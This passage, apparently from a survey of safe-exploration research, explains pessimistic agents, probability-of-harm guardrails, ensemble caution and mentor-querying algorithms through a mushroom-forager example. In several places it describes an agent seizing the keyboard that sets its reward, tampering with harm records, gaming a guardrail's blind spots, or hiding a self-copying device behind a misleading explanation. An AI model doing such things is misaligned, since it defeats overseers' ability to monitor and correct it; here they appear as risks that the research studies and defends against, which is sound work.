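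The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so the mentor averages 3/4. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, so an observer with enough data could always tell the two apart. Cohen and Hutter argue only informally about how much better the agent could do in a complex world. They suggest that an agent with β = 0.99 should roughly be able to act on any pattern that its evidence makes at least 99% likely to be real, and they think people often miss such patterns.

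These results don't show how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance bound for agents in such general worlds, and traps make regret bounds impossible. The requests may also never stop if their probability falls as slowly as 1/t. As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so the result would hold even if the elder led the forager into a trap.

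### Bounding the probability of harm

The pessimistic agent treats every new event as a possible disaster because nobody has told it which outcomes are bad. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition of harm. One system proposes an action, and a separate guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold C. The guardrail doesn't know which theory of the world is true, so it needs an estimate that is unlikely to be lower than the true probability.

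They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote may overrule the member who is right. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate will be at least as high as the correct member's. But a member with an absurd theory could then block every action, so the guardrail has to account for how plausible each theory is.

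In the simpler case, the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, such as a daily report on one randomly chosen animal's dinner. P(t | D) is the posterior weight of theory t given the data D, and H(t) is the probability of harm under t. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product P(t | D) × H(t) and uses that theory's H(t) as its estimate of the probability of harm.

As data accumulate, the true theory t\* almost surely gets the highest posterior weight and keeps it. If s is the theory that the guardrail picks, then from that point on

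P(t\* | D) × H(s) ≥ P(s | D) × H(s) ≥ P(t\* | D) × H(t\*)

The first step holds because t\* has the highest weight, and the second because s has the highest product. Dividing by P(t\* | D) gives H(s) ≥ H(t\*), so the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

Suppose harm means death in the kind 40 example, and the harmless and mild-illness models each give a 0.1% chance of a fatal allergy. Multiplying each model's weight by its probability of death gives 0.0009 for the harmless model, 0.00007 for the mild-illness model and 0.03 for the lethal model. The lethal model's product is the highest, so the guardrail uses its estimate, a probability of 1, and blocks the meal. It stops blocking once evidence lowers the lethal model's weight below about 0.001. If the other two models gave death a probability of exactly zero, the lethal model would have the highest product however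 small its weight became, and the guardrail would block kind 40 forever.

This guarantee begins only after enough data, and the proof doesn't say how much is enough. The forager's own meals are also not independent draws, because what she eats today depends on what she has learned. For observations of this kind, Bengio and colleagues use the argument from step 6 above. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight w. It follows that, at every moment,

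H(t\*) ≤ the highest value of P(t | D) × H(t) / (δ × w)

With δ = 0.05 and w = 0.2, the formula divides each product by 0.01. For kind 40 it gives 0.03/0.01 = 3, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

Dropping implausible theories gives a better bound. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. The highest H among the kept theories is then at least the true H. For kind 40, the lethal model has 3% of the combined weight, so α = 0.009 keeps it and the estimate is 1. With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops the lethal model and estimates 0.1%, but this α is too high for the 95% guarantee.

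The forager can't calculate δ × w exactly because she doesn't know which theory is true. If she gives all 4,950 lethal pairs the same weight, then w is 1/4,950, and α must be below about 0.00001 for 95% confidence.

### Comparing the two guarantees

Both proofs need the true world to be on the list and rely on its weight not falling too far. With w = 0.2, that weight stays above 0.01 with at least 95% probability. Bengio and colleagues need only the true theory to survive, so they can use 0.01 as the cutoff for keeping theories. Cohen and Hutter also need the copy to survive. Its weight is c times the true world's, so when c is 0.01 they have to keep world-models with weights as low as 0.0001, and much lower for complicated events.

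The harm bounds also apply to repeated actions, and they don't block a new action if it is harmless under every plausible theory. But unlike the pessimistic agent, they require a definition of harm and a way of learning about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee limits the chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time, whereas a guardrail limits the chance of harm from each action. The designer of a guardrail therefore has to derive the threshold C from the acceptable chance of harm over the agent's lifetime. Bengio and colleagues don't prove anything about how much reward the agent will earn, and a guardrail that blocked every action would satisfy all their bounds.

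Both papers apply their method to an agent that interferes with the signals it learns from. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent with two world-models that fit all its experience. In one, its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and in the other, on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models doesn't, because it expects the takeover to displease the operators. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories about the agent's data. In the first, the data show when harm occurs, and in the second, they show when someone records harm. The data can't distinguish these theories until the recording fails. A guardrail with a low enough α therefore keeps both, and it can block a first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering counts as harm under the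 first theory.

### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent choosing among ten slot machines. The agent knows which of ten features each machine has. A hidden list determines which features pay, and a machine's average payout is the number of paying features it has. Actual payouts vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates these weights after every payout. If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the agent dies.

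Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the average payout they would expect from the best of ten randomly generated machines. A machine with exactly that average explodes on half its plays, so the most profitable machines are also the most dangerous. The agent plays at most 25 times, and the game ends early if the guardrail blocks every machine. They ran 10,000 games with each setting.

They compared their two main guardrails with one that averages the probability of harm over all theories and a "cheating" one that uses the true theory. With a low threshold C, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no deaths and the averaging one allowed none. At C = 0.1, even the cheating guardrail allowed many. The averaging guardrail also allowed frequent deaths at higher thresholds, and the agent generally earned less with it than with the cheating guardrail.

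The results for the guardrail that drops implausible theories depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. Lowering α toward 0 made it block almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At values in between, it performed a little better or a little worse than simple averaging. The guardrail designed for independent observations was about as strict as this one with a low α, although the games did not meet its assumptions.

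This only weakly supports using the bounds in practice. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005, and at values that low the guardrail blocks almost everything. Higher values of α overestimated the danger more often than the theory allows, but mainly on the safer machines. For plays with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated the danger.

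Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. The first is excessive caution, which can arise because a simple theory may fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour. Three others concern computation. A guardrail would have to estimate the weights of a huge number of theories, quickly find the plausible one that predicts the most danger, and perhaps work with partial theories, much as people imagine what could go wrong. Another problem is how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event that can be given a probability. Finally, if a neural network estimates that probability, the agent proposing the actions may learn to find those whose danger the network underestimates.

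### Approximating pessimism with neural networks

One practical substitute for a list of weighted world-models is a large group of neural networks trained on the same data. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards, each from a different random starting point. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for situations like those in the data and to differ for unfamiliar ones, so the spread of the predictions can be used in place of a posterior.

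Their agent chooses its policy by a method called k-of-N. In each round, it picks N networks at random, finds the k that predict the lowest reward for its current policy, and adjusts the policy to raise the average of those k predictions. The agent is very cautious with k = 1 and N = 20, while setting k = N makes it use the average of all N predictions.

The k-of-N method can detect a danger that β = 0.95 misses, because it scores a policy by its worst outcomes among all the world-models, while β = 0.95 drops the least likely world-models, however bad they are. As N grows with k at 5% of N, a policy's score approaches its average value in the worst 5% of cases. For kind 40, these would be the 3% of cases where it is lethal and another 2% where it causes mild illness. Their average is (0.03 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.7)/0.05 = 0.28, which is below the 0.5 from roots, so the forager refuses.

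Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained agents on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. An agent earned 1 for naming the digit correctly, 0 for naming it wrongly, and always 0.25 for an eleventh action, which they call asking for help. Nothing told the agent what this action meant. They then showed the agents pictures of clothing and letters, for which no digit was correct, and counted how often they asked for help.

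An agent that relied on a single network asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help with 89% of them and 68% of the letters when it worked out a separate policy for each image. The letters it tried to name mostly looked like digits, such as o, s and z. Caution did little harm on familiar images. All the agents named at least 96.9% of new digits correctly, and even the most cautious asked for help with fewer than 2%.

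When the 1-of-20 agent had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help with only 29% of them. This version picked the network with the lowest average prediction over the whole set, but that network's predictions for many individual pictures could still be too high.

In an earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain why the agents settled on the help action. It always gives the same reward, so every network learns to predict 0.25 for it whatever the image shows. When the image is strange, the networks disagree about the other ten actions, so for any guess, at least one network usually predicts a low reward.

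The agents therefore have to learn which action is safe. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digit images, greater pessimism no longer made the agents ask for help more often. The networks had too little data to learn that asking for help always gave about the same reward. Similarly, a forager who had eaten roots only twice might be as unsure of them as of the mushrooms. With 10% of the images, greater pessimism again made the agents ask for help more often, and the effect was even stronger than with all the images.

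Another task had no help action. Answering with a higher digit earned more points if correct but lost more if wrong, from 2/9 of a point for a wrong "0" to 11/9 for a wrong "9". The cautious agents tended to choose lower digits for pictures of clothing. The researchers then added a help action that was sometimes unavailable, with a penalty of 11/9 for choosing it at those times. The cautious agents used it only when it was available.

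The last task was a simple driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and the agent lost points for driving over them. In the test, obstacles also appeared on the road. Agents that averaged over the networks nearly always drove at full speed, as they had learned to do on a clear road. The more cautious agents drove more slowly because some of the networks predicted that driving over an obstacle on the road would lose as many points as driving over one beside it. As a result, they hit fewer obstacles, and at lower speeds.

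These experiments show that disagreement among networks can produce sensible caution without anyone specifying the danger, but they provide no guarantee like those of Cohen and Hutter or Bengio and colleagues. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that their method converges on the best k-of-N policy for the beliefs it is given, but if all 2,000 networks make the same mistake, the method will make it too. The agents were uncertain only about rewards and knew exactly how each action would change their situation. The forager has the opposite problem, because she knows death is bad but not which mushrooms cause it. For each digit experiment, training the networks took about 50 hours on a graphics processor, and the method as implemented works only for problems small enough to list every situation in a table.

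*Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies an agent that can abstain but has no mentor. In each round, the agent sees a new case and either abstains, which earns 0, or carries out a task in a fixed way. The reward for acting has an upper limit but no lower limit. The algorithm marks out a trusted region of cases and acts only within it, where the evidence so far does not establish that acting is harmful. If similar cases have similar rewards and cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent's average regret per round falls towards zero.

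The forager would need both assumptions to hold, and a lethal mushroom that closely resembles an edible one would cast doubt on the assumption about similar cases. The model also always gives the agent another round, so the agent can learn even from a very large loss, whereas the forager can't learn from a fatal one.

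## Asking someone who knows

If a guide who has eaten the forest's mushrooms for 40 years chooses some of the forager's dinners, she can learn which kinds are harmless without being the first to taste them. Parents do something similar for children. According to Cohen and colleagues, parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she might break an arm but not her neck. Meanwhile, the child is supposed to form beliefs accurate enough that she can later judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate, without missing any.

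An agent with a mentor needs a rule for when to ask. If it always asks, it uses up the mentor's time and can never do better than the mentor. Its designer also has to decide what it may infer from an answer. When the guide eats kind 57, the forager learns about kind 57, but she may or may not learn something about the kinds he passed over. Any guarantee about the agent also depends on an assumption about the mentor. Three other lines of research differ from the pessimistic agent on these points.

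### Asking when the guide might refuse

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to a mentor and then see what the mentor does and what happens next. Each of the agent's hypotheses pairs a world-model with a policy that the mentor might be following in that world, so the agent can treat the mentor's habits as evidence about the world.

Suppose the forager has 4,950 hypotheses, one for each possible lethal pair. In each of them, the guide never eats the two lethal kinds and eats the other 98 equally often. She starts with equal weights and does the following:

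1. As in Thompson sampling, she draws one hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it, here for a fixed number of days.
2. Before each action, she checks all the hypotheses still on her list. If any of them gives the guide no chance of taking that action, she lets him choose instead.
3. She updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the guide's choice and its result.
4. She deletes every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.
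5. If she deletes the one she was following, she spends the remaining days on actions that the guide might take under every hypothesis left. When there is no such action, she asks.

Suppose her best policy under each hypothesis is to eat the lowest-numbered harmless kind. On the first morning she will most likely plan to eat kind 1. In 99 of her hypotheses kind 1 is lethal and the guide never eats it, so she asks him. He picks kind 57. She can now delete the 99 hypotheses in which kind 57 is lethal, but kind 1 is still lethal in 98 of the others, so she asks again the next time she plans to eat it. If kind 1 is harmless, the guide will take about 98 meals on average to pick it. A more flexible forager would keep eating kind 57 and ask only once, but Kosoy's algorithm fixes one best policy for each hypothesis in advance.

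The requests can't go on forever, because each one is informative. The forager asks about kind 1 only when some hypotheses predict that the guide will never eat it and at least one predicts that he sometimes will, so whatever he does should shift the hypotheses' weights. If the guide takes the best action with a probability above ε, each request reduces her uncertainty on average by at least an amount proportional to η × ε. Her initial uncertainty is finite, so the expected number of requests is finite.

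The forager can act without being certain because she deletes unlikely hypotheses, but she may delete the true one. The chance that she does is at most η times the number of other hypotheses. With 4,950 hypotheses, an η of one in 500,000 keeps this chance below 1%. A smaller η would be safer but would raise the limit on her requests.

The guarantee requires a mentor who is "sane" in Kosoy's sense: he never enters a trap, and in every situation there is a long-run best action that he takes with probability above ε. He need not be good at finding food. In a world with no traps, a mentor who acted entirely at random would qualify, so an agent that always asked could do very badly.

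Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy, not with the mentor. If the agent plans about h rounds ahead, its average loss per round is at most proportional to 1/h^(1/4), and the number of requests to the mentor grows roughly as h^(1/4). Planning 10,000 times further ahead therefore divides the limit on the loss by ten and multiplies the requests by about ten. The average includes every round from the first, so it includes the full loss from dying while learning. A comment on *Value learning is only asymptotically safe* therefore describes the method as "safe not just asymptotically".

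These limits involve very large constants. For the forager's 4,950 hypotheses, the limit on the loss is informative only if she plans more than about 10^25 days ahead, even ignoring a constant that the proof does not specify. In the example she needed about 98 requests, so the method can work far better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also applies only when the numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions are finite.

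Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as taking an action in a situation only after seeing the mentor take it there. Asked by a reader whether this was so, Kosoy answered "not quite", because the agent starts with a prior over pairs of worlds and mentor policies. Suppose that in every hypothesis the forager considers, the guide eats either all the white-gilled kinds or none of them. If she sees him eat one, she can eat the rest without having seen him eat them. How much she can infer depends on her prior, and if it groups too many kinds together, she could eat a deadly one.

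### Asking when there is most to learn

In response to their theorem about fatal exploration, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee. It leaves all exploration to a mentor and otherwise maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. It is most likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to learn the most from watching.

Mentee measures learning by how much its weights would change, using a standard formula for the difference between two sets of probabilities. It considers lessons of different lengths, in which the mentor would choose the next action, the next two actions and so on. For each length, it divides the learning it expects by the number of steps, multiplies by a constant that the designer sets and caps the result at 1. The chance of asking is a weighted average of these numbers. One-step lessons count for half of the average, two-step lessons for a sixth and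 three-step lessons for a twelfth. The average also includes the learning that Mentee expected a few steps ago, so that it doesn't drop a long lesson after the first step.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee has the same two guarantees as the pessimistic agent: its chance of asking falls to zero, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor. If the chance of asking exceeded some fixed level infinitely often, the agent would expect to learn a fixed amount each time and would often learn it. Its total learning would be infinite, which is impossible because it began with finite uncertainty. Once the agent has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can tell whether its own policy earns less than the mentor's.

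Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this one covers any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, as long as the mentor's policy is on the agent's list. But, as with the pessimistic agent, a Mentee already in a trap can satisfy the theorem's guarantee. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe. The agent can still destroy itself while acting on a mistaken belief.

The forager shows how easily this could happen. Identifying the lethal pair would take about 12.3 bits of information. Watching the guide survive one new kind rules out 99 of the 4,950 pairs, a gain of only 0.03 bits. With the constant at 0.1, the value Cohen and colleagues used in their experiments, the forager's chance of asking on the first morning is well under 1%. If she doesn't ask, she maximizes expected reward, which with the original daily rewards means eating an unknown mushroom and accepting a 2% chance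 of death. A designer could make her ask more often by raising the constant, but her chance of asking would still depend on how much she can learn, not on the danger she is in.

Mentee also learns less from its mentor's choices. It keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about the mentor, so it learns only about the mentor from each choice, and about the world from what happens next. If the guide walks past kind 40 every day for ten years, Kosoy's forager could become almost certain that kind 40 is lethal, while a forager who reasoned like Mentee would conclude only that the guide doesn't eat it.

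Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated world of 100 squares. Some squares held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Others held traps, and an agent that entered one received −30 on every step from then on. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three other agents: Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor on about 6.7% of its steps.

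The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had a mentor who knew where every trap was. But it shows that an agent can learn to outperform a mentor who doesn't know where the rewards are. Other random seeds gave similar results.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's agent and Mentee both must keep weights over many complete accounts of the world, which is rarely practical. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses a measure of how similar two situations are.

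In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that it has avoided one so far. The product of the payoffs is its chance of surviving all T rounds. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. They want regret to fall towards zero as T grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds. The usual goal of sublinear regret would be too weak here.

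The agent never sees its payoffs. By nightfall the forager knows she has survived, but not whether the risk she took was 1% or zero. She learns only from what the guide does when she asks.

The main assumption is "local generalization". Let x and x′ be two situations. If the agent is in x but does what the mentor would do in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

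L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. Without some such assumption the task is impossible. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent could not afford a single mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can manage this with few requests, even under otherwise favourable conditions.

#### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent may have to choose between constant supervision and near-certain catastrophe. Suppose every mushroom in another forest has a shade between 0 (white) and 1 (black), and the forager must either boil it or soak it. The scale is divided into narrow bands, and in each band one treatment carries no risk while the other carries some. Knowing the safe treatment in one band doesn't help the forager predict the safe treatment in the next. The risk from the wrong treatment is greatest in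 the middle of a band and falls to zero at its edges, so this forest still satisfies the similarity condition.

Let L be 1 and let there be 10,000 bands. The wrong treatment then adds a risk of at most one in 20,000 and on average one in 40,000. The forager eats a million mushrooms and asks about at most 1,000 of them, so at least nine-tenths of the bands remain a mystery to her. In those bands she can only guess, and she gets about 450,000 treatments wrong. Her chance of surviving them all is about

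e^(−450,000/40,000) ≈ 0.000013

or one in 77,000. The guide, who knows every band, always survives.

Plaut and colleagues make the number of bands grow faster than the number of requests but more slowly than the number of rounds. The agent then has to guess in most bands, and the small risks add up to near-certain death. If L = 1 and there were as many bands as rounds, each risk would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

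#### When the guide's policy is simple enough

The guide's policy in that forest is extremely complicated. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if it knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that contains the mentor's. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class includes a policy producing each possible combination of actions. The class of rules of the form "boil every mushroom darker than some shade and soak the rest" has a VC dimension of 1. Any one mushroom is boiled under some of these rules and soaked under others, but no rule has the agent boil the lighter of two mushrooms and soak the darker.

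Low VC dimension is enough if nobody can choose the situations too precisely. If an adversary could keep offering mushrooms of exactly the shade she was least sure about, the forager could make mistakes forever, even under this simple class of rules. The other sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes such an adversary can force on the best learner. The agents in both cases use the same algorithm:

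1. Make a finite list of policies that closely approximates the whole class, and give each policy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, ask the mentor with a fixed probability p. Whenever this happens, reduce the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy from the list in proportion to the weights and see what action it recommends.
4. Among the recorded situations in which the mentor took that action, find the one closest to the present situation.
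5. If even that one is further away than a set distance, ask the mentor and record his answer. Otherwise take the recommended action.

The random requests make mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk that each one adds. If the agent boils a mushroom that the guide would have soaked, it has already seen the guide boil one of nearly the same shade, so the added risk is at most L times the small difference in shade.

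Suppose shade is the only relevant feature and there are a million rounds. With the settings that Plaut and colleagues recommend, the set distance is 0.0001 and p is 10%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes on the order of 100 mistakes. With L = 1, each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total is about 1%, and it falls roughly as 1/T^(1/3) as the number of rounds, T, grows.

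These rates get much worse as the number of features rises. With ten features, p is still 72% after a million rounds, and it falls to 10% only when T reaches 10^42. The algorithm also has to work through a list of policies, which under the proof can contain up to about 10^56 policies for a VC dimension of 10 and the settings used for shade. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a faster method exists.

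Deadly options that look like safe ones are a problem for the similarity condition. If the guide eats one mushroom and refuses another at a distance of 0.01, and the second is certain to kill, L must be at least 100, and the limit on regret rises in proportion. Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent can measure distance using any description of its situation under which the condition holds, not just its appearance. The agent doesn't need to know L or the details of the description, only how far apart two situations are. This helps if the two mushrooms smell different and the distances reflect smell, but a forager who judged similarity by sight would eat the second mushroom without asking.

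### From staying alive to eating well

An agent that copies a cautious mentor may survive but earn little reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, extend the results to reward in worlds with traps. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn over the same number of rounds, starting from the same place. The difference can grow over time, but the average difference per round must fall to zero, and so must the rate at which the agent asks for help.

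They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the sense of the earlier work also meets this standard. The earlier guarantee requires more than staying alive. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are, and the guarantee must hold for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity condition. One such function is the reward itself. If the forager eats roots while the guide feasts on mushrooms every day, she fails under that function, even though she is safe under another.

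The proof splits the lost reward into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation and the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would. To limit the second loss, Plaut and colleagues use payoff functions based on the chance of reaching particular situations. The similarity condition must therefore also apply to what happens after an action, so that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation leads to similar results.

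Plaut and colleagues describe this as the first guarantee of its kind for worlds where some mistakes are permanent. They exclude Kosoy's result because it describes how regret changes as the agent plans further ahead, not what happens to a given agent over time. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because their own algorithm must be given the number of rounds before it starts, just as Kosoy's must be given how far ahead to plan. Neither result guarantees that one fixed agent will keep improving forever. Kosoy had also argued, when discussing an earlier version, that counting rewards up to a fixed deadline would leave the theorems much the same. The clearer advantage of the newer result is that it needs no finite list of worlds.

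### What the mentor has to be like

| | Kosoy | Cohen and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mentor** | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes a best action | Follows a policy on the agent's list | Follows a policy from a known, simple class |
| **World** | One of a finite list | Any that a computer could simulate | Any in which the mentor's choices carry over to similar situations |
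| **Standard the agent approaches** | The best possible policy | At least the mentor's policy | The mentor's policy |

A guarantee that an agent will match its mentor can hold even when the mentor is poor, but it then offers little protection. If the guide will probably poison himself within a year, the forager can match him by doing the same. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such person exists, it may be better not to use the agent.

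#### How Kosoy's demands changed

Kosoy's first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required far more of the mentor, who knew both the world and the reward while the agent knew neither. One example has three buttons: the first leads to a trap, the second earns nothing, and the third earns 1. The mentor presses the third button only slightly more often than the second, so alone he earns about half of what he could. The agent watches long enough to see which button he prefers and then presses only that one.

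The mentor must hardly ever press the first button. For an agent that plans t rounds ahead, his chance of pressing it has to shrink faster than e^(−t^(2/3)) as t grows, and that expression is already about 10^(−43) when t is 1,000. A reader objected that any fixed chance of entering the trap would eventually lead to disaster. Kosoy replied that the chance isn't fixed, because the theorem concerns a series of agents and mentors, one pair for each planning horizon, and the mentors become more careful as more is at stake. This answers the mathematical objection, but few people become that careful when the stakes rise.

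The next version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, introduced the requirement described above, that the mentor avoids traps and has some chance of taking a nearly optimal action. In exchange, the agent had to see its own rewards, and the proof covered only worlds with finitely many situations.

Michael Cohen, commenting on Kosoy's 2017 post, suspected that the result applied only to ergodic worlds. The proof discards any situation that can't be reached from the start, and he pointed out that this might leave only one situation. He seems to have confused reachability with ergodicity. The proof requires every situation to be reachable from the start, whereas ergodicity also requires a way back. The forager can reach death from her first morning, so death stays in the model even though she can't return from it.

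A sane mentor must still be able to avoid every catastrophe himself, so the agent can't rescue him from one he doesn't know how to prevent. A further version removes this limit, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate. Suppose a disaster has a small chance of striking each minute, and only a long code can prevent it. The mentor types at random, so on his own he would nearly always find the code too late. But he has some chance of confirming the right code when it is on the screen, and he almost never confirms a wrong one. An agent with a short list of possible codes can enter them one at a time and let him decide whether to confirm each, which nearly always prevents the disaster.

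So the mentor only has to recognize a solution. A still later scheme, which a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls timeline-driven delegative learning, also requires certain things of people. For example, according to the commenter, people's estimates of the chance of success must be well calibrated.

#### Dangers the guide avoids by habit

A guide can avoid a danger without knowing that it is one. For example, he may never have eaten two particular wild foods on the same day, only because they grow on opposite sides of the forest. He may tell the forager that the combination is safe if she asks, but he won't serve it if she lets him choose dinner.

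Cohen and colleagues say that letting a mentor veto the agent's plans works better than letting him act in its place when he can recognize danger as it arises, because a veto interferes less with a competent agent. But they argue that in complex worlds, a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to see that they are dangerous. He might then fail to veto them if the agent proposed them, which is a reason to let him act instead.

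The guide's habits protect an agent only while it follows them. When Mentee isn't asking the guide, it makes its own plans. If it has seen the guide eat two kinds of food on separate days, and has no world-model in which the combination kills, it may serve both for dinner. Kosoy's agent would ask first if, under one of its remaining hypotheses, the guide never combined them. This requires the agent's list of hypotheses to include that one, and one critic of Kosoy's method suspected that finding the right list was the main difficulty.

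The opposite problem is a mentor who occasionally makes mistakes. Kosoy's algorithm checks only whether the mentor has any chance of taking an action, not how large that chance is. Someone asked about a trap that the mentor enters one time in a billion. If every remaining hypothesis allows for that mistake, the algorithm allows the action, and the agent could take it every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a mentor isn't sane, but no real guide has exactly zero chance of making such a mistake. Kosoy suggested keeping the agent's whole policy statistically close to the mentor's. If the mentor loses long-term value only slowly, an agent that stays close enough to him should also lose it only slowly, though it would have less freedom to improve on him.

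#### Plans the guide does not understand

Another critic asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that a sane mentor exists. A person may act sensibly when left alone and still be unable to take over halfway through an agent's plan. If the agent is building a nuclear reactor and hands over the controls, someone who doesn't understand reactors can't be relied on to act safely.

Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and proposed that the mentor keep a diary, recording the reasoning behind each choice as fully as possible. The agent would learn to do the same, so whoever took over could read why the work had reached that point. The critic thought this amounted to requiring that people can understand the agent's reasoning. Kosoy replied that the agent would learn to explain itself without a separate technique, because the mentor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation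 of it, and the agent does only what the mentor might do.

The argument works if the mentor can tell a good explanation from a bad one. In another exchange, a critic imagined an agent that builds a complicated device and a mentor who doesn't realize the device will copy itself and consume everything around it. An inaccurate diary entry could make such a device look harmless. With the diary, the mentor has to judge an account of a reactor rather than understand the reactor itself. That is easier, but many people still couldn't do it.

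The agent might also interfere with the mentor or the reward signal. Kosoy's versions allow for "corrupt" situations, in which the mentor's choices or the rewards become unreliable, and count entering one as a lasting loss. Under their assumptions, the agent avoids these situations, and according to MIRI, the mentor can't lead it into them either. A critic complained that this requires the mentor never to go anywhere that tampering could occur, which assumes much of the problem is already solved.

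### What the guide can settle for the forager

Suppose the forager knows that exactly two of the 100 kinds are lethal, and she has watched the guide for years. He has eaten 60 kinds without harm and has never touched the other 40. She can therefore conclude that the 60 are safe without eating any herself.

The two lethal kinds must be among the other 40, so each of those now has a 5% chance of being lethal, up from 2% before she met him. Whether she can infer more depends on why he avoids them. If he had been choosing evenly among all the harmless kinds, he would almost certainly have eaten all 98 by now, leaving only the two lethal ones. He hasn't, so taste or habit must explain at least 38 of his refusals, but she can't tell which 38 from his behaviour alone.

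The forager could ask him. He might know that one kind killed his brother, which would tell her that kind is lethal. About the others, he might know only that his family never ate them. If she treats every refusal to eat a kind as a warning, she stays safe but needlessly avoids 38 good foods. To accept one of the 40 at her threshold of 0.1%, she would need evidence about 53 times as likely if the kind is edible as if it is lethal.

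Then a storm brings in a kind of mushroom that nobody in the forest has seen. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues would notice that it is unlike anything on record and send her to the guide. In all three lines of research, the mentor has a policy for every situation, so he always answers. But the real guide has never seen this mushroom either. If he eats it, he is exploring in her place, and it may kill him.

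## Learning that an option is safe before taking it

When nobody in the forest knows a new kind of mushroom, the forager can start by eating a crumb and seeing how she feels. If the harm from poisons in this forest increases gradually with the dose, she will feel slightly ill at a dose well below the amount that would kill her. She can then use her reaction to each portion to judge whether a slightly bigger one is safe.

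### Expanding from a safe starting point

She gives each portion a safety score. The score is 1 if she feels perfectly well, and she dies if it falls below 0. She also needs to know the limit on how fast the score can change, called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the score changes by at most 2 for every extra meal's worth of mushroom.

1. Before she eats anything, her score is 1. It can't fall below 0 until she has eaten more than half a meal, so every portion up to 0.5 is safe.
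2. She eats half a meal and scores 0.8. Losing 0.8 would take at least another 0.4 of a meal, so portions up to 0.9 are safe.
3. On another day she eats 0.9 of a meal and scores 0.6. Portions up to 1.2 are now safe, so she can eat a full dinner.

If the limit is really 4, only the first quarter of a meal was certain to be safe. Half a meal could have taken her score down to 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, so she would have missed a danger at the first step even though her arithmetic was correct. Surviving that step wouldn't reveal the error, because a fall of 0.2 over half a meal is consistent with a limit of either 2 or 4. The next 0.4 of a meal could then take her from 0.8 to −0.8.

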